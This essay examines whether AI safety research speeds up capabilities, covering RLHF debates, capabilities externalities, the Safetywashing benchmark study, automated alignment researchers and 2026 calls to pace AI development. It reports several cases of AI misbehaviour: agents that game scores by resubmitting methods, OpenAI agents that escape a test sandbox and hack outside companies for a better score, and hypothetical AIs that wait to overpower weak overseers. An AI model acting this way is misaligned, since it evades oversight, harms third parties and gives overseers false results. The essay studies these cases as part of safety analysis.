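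Conjecture and Christiano also disagreed about safety. Conjecture pointed out that nobody can tell in advance which capabilities are safe in which models, so a technique that is harmless in GPT-3 may be dangerous in GPT-4. That could be an argument for finding the technique while GPT-3 is the best model available, as Christiano would prefer, but Conjecture answered that developers would then build it into later models sooner.

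Christiano's preference for expensive training runs has a similar problem. If nobody can spend more than $100 billion on one run, a company spending $1 billion can still increase its spending a hundredfold, while one spending $10 billion can increase it only tenfold. The risk of a sudden jump is therefore lower once spending has reached $10 billion. But the limit may also rise, because investors may be willing to provide far more after seeing a $10 billion run pay off.

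Because the effects are so uncertain, Conjecture wanted anyone who advances capabilities for the sake of alignment to have an overwhelming case for doing so. It said that people can gain money and prestige by finding such arguments, and that any one group can act on them without asking the others. This is a good reason to distrust researchers' estimates of the harm they do, including Christiano's. He accepted a similar point about dangerous experiments, writing that people probably underestimate the risks of their own work and that outsiders should hold them accountable. Still, a project that shortens timelines by three days should not need as strong a case as one that shortens them by four months, so estimates are needed even under Conjecture's rule.

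### What a week was worth in 2018

Christiano also argued in the footnote that bringing "a ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week was not a major loss, because so little work on reducing AI risk was happening each week in 2018. He thought the earlier wake-up might even have been good.

How much a lost week matters depends on which week it is. If ChatGPT's release makes the field grow, an earlier release also starts the period of rapid work earlier, and the field loses only a week from the slower period before it. If the field grows on its own schedule, it loses a week from the end. If researchers by then get 20 times as much done in a week as they did in 2018, the loss is 20 times larger than losing a week in 2018.

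Christiano had reason to expect the smaller loss, because he thought most effective safety work depended on nearly dangerous systems, which would also arrive a week earlier. His argument is weaker if safety research needs years of theory that only a few people can do, as the theory camp believed. It also does not apply to laws or treaties that take a fixed time to negotiate, unless the alarm that prompts them also comes a week earlier.

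### Putting the benefits into weeks

The estimates above cover only the harm. Christiano's main claim was that early work on RLHF had helped safety more than it had harmed it, partly by making it easier to build realistic examples of dangerous behaviour, such as an AI that behaves well until it can overpower a deliberately weak overseer. Researchers could use such examples to test possible remedies and to persuade AI companies to slow down.

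On 11 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano had a written conversation with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture about how much companies might slow down. He expected concern to delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that was heading for disaster. He thought longer delays would be hard for political and institutional reasons.

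These forecasts can be roughly compared with the estimates of time lost. If early RLHF work raises the probability of a one-year delay by one percentage point, it gains 3.65 days on average, which is about as much as Christiano thought he had shortened timelines. If RLHF instead shortened timelines by 4–8 weeks, as Habryka's figures imply, the probability has to rise by about 8–15 percentage points to make up for it. A one-point increase is easy to believe, but 15 points would be a lot to credit to any single line of research. A week gained near the end of the timeline may be worth more than one lost in 2018, which would lower both thresholds.

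Alfour argued that even one point might be too optimistic. He expected companies to dismiss a laboratory demonstration by saying that the system they had released was not dangerous. Outside the laboratory, a capable AI would wait to act until it was likely to succeed, so people might never see a failed attempt. Christiano replied that companies had not slowed down so far because existing systems really did pose very little risk. He thought that once systems were capable enough to carry out a takeover, an experiment showing that similar ones would attempt it should convince OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

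They also disagreed about how much companies would invest in alignment. Christiano predicted 5–50% of total investment, depending on how serious the danger looked, while Alfour expected 1–5%. Alfour added that it would be hard to tell real alignment work from public relations, and that a company might be sincerely concerned and still fund research that achieved little.

Alfour and Christiano disagreed more deeply about what alignment methods could do. Alfour mainly feared that AI systems, their tools and the internet would form larger systems that pursued aims none of their parts had. Christiano broadly agreed that RLHF would not help with this, though he expected aligned AI systems to deal with it better than people when it arose. If Alfour was right about the main danger, RLHF loses most of its benefit and does not justify shortening timelines by even a few days. Christiano acknowledged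 in his January post that if the whole approach was impractical, this would be a powerful argument against RLHF, because most of its benefits would not be real.

Some objections to RLHF concerned harms that even an accurate estimate of the weeks lost would not measure. Critics said it hides bad behaviour without removing the cause, so developers stop looking for deeper solutions. Christiano answered that researchers could still train models without it, and that developers who lacked RLHF would use cruder fixes to hide the same problems. One commenter compared building deliberately dangerous examples to making viruses more infectious to study them. Christiano thought that experiments with weak AI systems and weak overseers did not carry this kind of risk, but he agreed that training a model to find out how close it was to a dangerous ability did.

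### More competitors, regulation and public alarm

Towards the end of their exchange, Christiano suggested that the number of people entering the field probably mattered more than the timelines. Habryka agreed that, besides shorter timelines, this worried him most about ChatGPT. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leading AI laboratories, which had operated with a lot of independence until then.

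On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, Christiano explained why the number of AI developers matters, although he was talking about AI in general and not about RLHF. Competition makes it harder for a developer to switch off a system that is behaving strangely, because rivals will keep theirs running. It also gives each developer an excuse to release something it does not fully understand, since somebody more reckless might release it first. He thought most of the harm ultimately came from the fact that "lots of people can develop AI".

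Extra competitors can raise the risk without changing the date. Suppose each leading developer has an independent 10% chance of skipping essential safeguards at the critical moment. The chance that at least one skips them is 27% with three developers and 41% with five. Competition would probably also raise each developer's 10% chance. If ChatGPT added even one serious competitor, that may have done more harm than the loss of a few weeks, and neither man's estimate in weeks measures that harm well. Habryka's allowance for an extreme race covers only the speedup.

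An earlier ChatGPT could have made regulation either harder or easier. Habryka thought AI would be much harder to regulate once Google and Microsoft were both committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The commenter also thought that sudden advances in chatbots and image generators might frighten the public into supporting regulation and taking AGI more seriously. If so, ChatGPT's earlier release gave governments an earlier warning, and the extra time to act made up for some of the time lost.

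The early 2023 estimates also could not account for the reasoning models of 2024–2025, which developers trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The software and experience that Irving's team had built up at OpenAI may have helped produce these models. For example, if the team's work brought reasoning models forward by two months, and dangerous AI by an eighth of that time, the additional speedup would be about a week, which is more than Christiano's estimate for all his work. But OpenAI also had Schulman and other reinforcement learning specialists, who might have built the same tools without any safety team. In that case, the additional speedup would be close to zero.

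Nineteen months after his first essay on the subject, Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes human control. If he is right, an AI that faithfully does what people want may still help some of them build terrible weapons. Alignment research would then make up for less of the lost time than Christiano assumed, and agreeing on how many weeks were lost would not settle whether the work was worthwhile.

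## 2022–2026: Attempts to measure the side effect and to limit it

Christiano and Habryka were guessing at the side effects of work that was already years old. Seven months before their exchange, the machine learning researchers Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety researchers measure such effects in their own work and report them along with their results. They called these effects "capabilities externalities". They did not regard capabilities as bad in themselves. A smarter model avoids some accidents, but it can do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it. Therefore, a researcher who improves a safety score by making the model smarter has not shown that anyone is safer.

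### Judging safety work by the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure a method's effect on both the safety goal and some standard sign of general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. Suppose two teams start from a model with a safety score of 60 and an accuracy of 75%. Both raise the safety score to 70, but the second team also raises accuracy to 80%. If ordinary models with 80% accuracy usually score about 70 for safety, the second team's model is no safer than is usual for its ability, while the first team's model is safer. The stricter form of the rule is to avoid raising general capabilities at all.

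Their example of work that passes was anomaly detection, or noticing when an input is unlike a system's training data. Ordinary image classifiers get better at this as they become more accurate, but Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the two measures against each other and found that detection can also improve with hardly any change in accuracy. They had worked on such a method themselves, and thought it might conceivably help AI systems choose which examples to learn from, but judged the risk small.

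Some researchers argued that training a model on people's preferences over everyday tasks, for example with RLHF, may make it more generally intelligent, because users prefer smarter models and the model learns to satisfy them across summarising, answering questions and writing code. They suggested modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

This verdict depends on what counts as a capability. Anthropic's 2022 experiments had found that RLHF did little to improve large models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning once the prompt included worked examples, so RLHF might nearly pass if judged by those tests alone. It fails more clearly on a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for researchers writing safety papers, which lists helpfulness and "executing clear instructions" among the goals of ordinary capabilities research. The questionnaire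 is the better test because the dispute over RLHF was largely about usefulness, though it relies on researchers to judge their own work.

The questionnaire also asks authors to name one way their work might hasten dangerous AI. In a sample answer about text games that test moral behaviour, the authors admitted modifying a popular software library to make GPT-2 produce text faster. They considered the effect small because similar tools already existed.

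Another sample answer shows a drawback of the rule. Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on pictures that an attacker has subtly altered. It easily passes the rule because it lowers accuracy on normal pictures and makes training considerably more expensive, but most people who use image classifiers do without it for the same reasons. Christiano and Leike had wanted alignment methods to be competitive so that companies would adopt them. A method that is both competitive and acceptable under the rule must leave capabilities almost unchanged, because a large gain would speed up AI and a large loss would discourage companies from using it.

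Hendrycks and Mazeika sometimes described the balance as a ratio, which can mislead when projects differ in size. Under the balance from the first section, with the field working at *r* = 5, a project that adds 20 months of safety progress and speeds up capabilities by two months has a net gain of 10. A project that adds one month of safety progress and speeds up capabilities by 0.05 months has a net gain of only 0.75, although its ratio is twice as good.

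They replied to two objections that empirical researchers might raise. The first was that some safety problems require more advanced models. They answered that many neglected problems do not, and that the rest of the field would supply those models anyway. They also doubted that a well-meaning company could keep a large lead over everyone else, or that racing for one would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety. Anthropic made the opposite argument to justify its own existence.

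### The Safetywashing study

Two years later Hendrycks and a larger team turned to the tests themselves. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. If they do not, a company can train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. The team called this "safetywashing", and measured the risk of it in three steps:

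1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. This sum became the capabilities score. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85, for example, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56.
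3. They ran the same models on safety benchmarks, turned the scales round where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer, and correlated the results with the capabilities score.

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so Σ*d*² is 4 and *ρ* is 0.8, or 80%.

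For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The team treated correlations below 40% as low. They also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with computing power |
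|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in scalable oversight | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in scalable oversight | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
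| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking acts in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

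About half of the benchmarks studied turned out to track capabilities closely, but their labels were a poor guide to which ones did. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both belong to machine ethics, but the first tests whether a model can recognise a wrong act and the second tests whether it commits one. The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse, so waiting for better models would not have solved those problems. The WMDP result is less surprising because the benchmark is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so models that know less score higher.

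Even the choice of formula can decide whether a measure of calibration correlates strongly with accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But their Brier scores, in the version for right and wrong answers, are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better, because the score also improves with accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

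Careful instructions from a benchmark's creators may not prevent its misuse. The bias benchmark BBQ has ambiguous questions, which test for prejudice, and unambiguous ones, which its creators included for comparison. Scores on the unambiguous questions had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as safety results for its Gemma models.

### What a correlation across models can tell

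The study compared models that different companies had built in different ways, and found that capable models tend to do well on TruthfulQA. This doesn't show that research on truthfulness makes models more capable, as people worried about acceleration claimed. The 81.2% correlation would hardly change if a team trained one model to avoid misconceptions without affecting its mathematical ability, or if the team discovered a trick that made every model better at reasoning. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the same model before and after the research, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended. Ren and colleagues accepted that such comparisons can isolate a safety property, but thought that researchers would stop making them once a benchmark became popular.

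A low correlation with general ability also does not show that a line of research is harmless. Resistance to jailbreaks was only weakly related to general ability, and more capable models were if anything slightly worse at it. But Habryka had complained that RLHF stopped chatbots from embarrassing their owners, and research on jailbreaks does the same. It could bring in a lot of money for larger models without raising any model's capabilities score.

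The study's criticism of scalable oversight has another gap. Researchers use GPQA because its questions are too hard for most people, so they can test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get it from a model that might mislead them. The relevant measure is how much the oversight method improves the person's accuracy. Ren and colleagues instead correlated ability with the models' own accuracy, which is bound to rise as ability does. They fairly pointed out, however, that people increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for work that simply improved performance in mathematics.

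The sample was also small. A correlation of 30% measured across 26 independent models is roughly compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −10% and 60%, and these models were not fully independent, because several came from the same families. The strong correlations are more reliable. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues wanted people to measure the correlations again as training methods changed.

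In the balance described earlier, the study helps estimate *s*, the safety gained, but provides almost no evidence about *c*, the time lost. If scaling will improve a property anyway, research on it adds little lasting safety, so even a small side effect may outweigh the benefit. The team advised researchers to choose problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. They also concluded that alignment theory had been a counterproductive guide to such choices, because its chains of verbal argument predicted the correlations badly. This criticism of the theory camp's method applied equally to Christiano's arguments for scalable oversight.

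### Whether to publish interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability studies the inner workings of networks. Its discoveries may not affect any benchmark until somebody uses them to design a new network, so testing a model before and after could miss the side effect.

Anthropic's researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will come next. By 2023 two papers on improving AI systems had cited this work as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed the influence. Safety researchers on Twitter worried about H3, a new network design that seemed to be partly inspired by interpretability research. The discussion led Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023).

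Hobbhahn and Chan distinguished three ways in which such research could advance capabilities:

- It might directly produce a better network. They knew of no case in which making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable.
- It might give capabilities researchers an idea, as induction heads had done.
- It might speed up their experiments. An engineer who can see whether a model has learned a concept does not need to train it and hope.

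Most advances in AI had so far come from broad insights and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks. This did not reassure the two authors, who thought that a tool's value for capabilities was probably proportional to its value for alignment, so interpretability might have done little harm only because it did not yet work very well. One researcher they consulted expected that detecting deception would require understanding networks well enough to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone with that understanding could probably also improve language models enormously.

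Publishing offered benefits such as new recruits and outside criticism, which MIRI had given up when it chose secrecy in 2018. Academics also need publications for their careers, and interpretability suited academic conferences better than most safety research, so it could attract people from outside the field.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share a result, with four progressively larger audiences to choose from: a few trusted people, the alignment forums, readers of public preprints, and major conferences. They thought a fundamental insight into how networks work should go to the smallest audience first, because nobody can take it back once it is online. They saw less risk in methods for detecting what a network represents, and very little in finding one more example of a known mechanism. They told beginners working without a mentor not to worry much,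 since a first project was very unlikely to be dangerous. They also warned that a record of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, because a few discoveries have most of the impact.

The researchers consulted disagreed widely about publishing interpretability work. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared results only among its members and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability, thought that what to research mattered more than whether to publish it. He opposed secrecy because interpretability seemed crucial to alignment and the field was still bad at it, and he considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard. Another researcher thought publishing almost everything was straightforwardly good. Stephen Casper noted that techniques for making networks interpretable usually make them perform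 worse, and said RLHF deserved the same scrutiny.

The most critical comments came from a reader who admired Anthropic's work on transformers but thought publishing it had probably been "pretty harmful". The reader argued that capabilities researchers will make more use of any shared insight because they outnumber alignment researchers and have an easier job. The reader also suggested that invitation-only workshops could attract good people with less risk. When asked how to keep results within a trusted group spanning several organisations, the reader had no better idea than keeping them inside one organisation. Another commenter saw no reason for a special rule about interpretability, and thought people should hold back a result from any field if they strongly suspect it advances capabilities.

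The recommendations thus depended on each author's judgement, with nobody to enforce them. Chan returned to the evidence in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3. He knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to the best models. Researchers often try to build extra structure into networks, and the benefit usually disappears when everyone trains larger ones. But he did not conclude that it was safe to publish everything. So few advances of any kind last that each failure is only weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

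In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford credits years of research on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates words to one another, with numerous fundamental improvements to models. He counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, which may be why he finds successes where Chan found none. His examples support the view that understanding networks helps people improve them, but they are weaker evidence about safety researchers, since many people who study attention simply want better models. Potts would like more methods for using analysis to improve models, which is what Soares feared.

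### When AI systems do the safety research

By 2026, AI models were doing some of this research too. In April, Anthropic wrote in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that the most advanced models were contributing to the development of their successors, and asked whether these models could help alignment researchers as much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argued in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment had more promising ideas than people to test them.

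Anthropic published a larger experiment in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix much smaller models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and submitted its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the score before trying again.

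The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The researchers combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so closing 80% of one gap and 20% of another counts as 40%, and a single benchmark with no improvement reduces the total to zero. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

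Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

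The evaluator rejected any method that clearly worsened the small model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Anthropic reported that the agents found fixes that passed this check for all ten problems. But a method that made the model better at mathematics would also have passed, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule would have required the researchers to report that gain as a possible side effect. Chen and colleagues were guarding against an alignment tax, and their headline results do not show whether the methods improved general ability.

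The research system is a more likely source of side effects than the methods it found. Its agents propose a change, train a model, read the score and try again. Chen and colleagues published their code, and anyone who replaced the safety benchmarks with programming tests would have an automated capabilities researcher. They did not try this, so there is no measurement of how well it would work. The code probably adds little for the leading companies, which were already using models to build new ones, but it could help smaller groups more. Capabilities work seems to have influenced safety research more than the reverse, since alignment researchers borrowed an ability that companies had developed for commercial reasons.

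Faster alignment training could also let companies sell new models sooner. In an early test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours fixing an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training. If that result holds up, a company could prepare a new model for customers in days. However, the unfinished version had already had some training relevant to alignment, and the test covered only the ten problems Sonnet was trying to fix, while Anthropic's full training had wider aims.

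Whether this kind of automation helps safety overall depends on how much of each field's work a program can score. Chen and colleagues chose problems with good benchmarks, and warned that harder failures might appear only during tasks that last for days. They expected that alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, "where feedback is easier to obtain". In a hypothetical case, alignment and dangerous AI each need ten more years of work, and automation does measurable work ten times faster. If half of the alignment work is measurable, it will take 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 years. If 90% of the capabilities work is measurable, it will take 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 years. Automation would speed up both fields, but alignment would be finished 3.6 years after dangerous AI.

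The unmeasurable half of the research resembles the work that Soares thought people had to do in sequence, while the measurable half is well suited to hundreds of half-hour experiments. The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from attempts with cheating, but cheating would be much harder to catch in research that has no benchmark.

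### From individual restraint to a common pace

Under the earlier proposals, individual researchers would choose their projects carefully, report side effects or hold back results. In 2026, people inside the companies began asking for limits on everyone at once.

An accident that summer made the idea more urgent. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a security evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

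A week after the disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, and Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

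The AI workers asked for tools to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, but did not say that anyone should use them yet, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms. OpenAI believed that AI might at some point accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". The post itself argues that without early action, companies and governments would have to coordinate too late or by much worse means.

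Dario Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that political institutions were far too slow for AI. He wrote that in only four years, models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he asked for a delay of a year or two. Even one year is more than three times 16 weeks, the highest figure in Habryka's original estimate for ChatGPT. A delay that long would more than offset the speedup that almost any single safety project could plausibly have caused.

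A common limit also avoids the main weakness of individual restraint. A researcher who holds back gains little time if someone else would do the same work, and a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down, yet still keep going itself because it cannot trust the others, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. An enforceable agreement would change that, but the July statement did not create one. The signatories' employers remained free to continue training while governments worked on the tools.

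Any limit on "automated AI development" would also have to address systems like Anthropic's automated alignment researchers. An exemption for safety research would be attractive because a delay is meant to let safety catch up, but the same system could do capabilities research if given different benchmarks, so inspectors would have to check what it was optimising. Even that might not be enough, because a company could choose one of the safety benchmarks on which Ren and colleagues found that scores rise with general ability, and make its models more capable in the name of safety.
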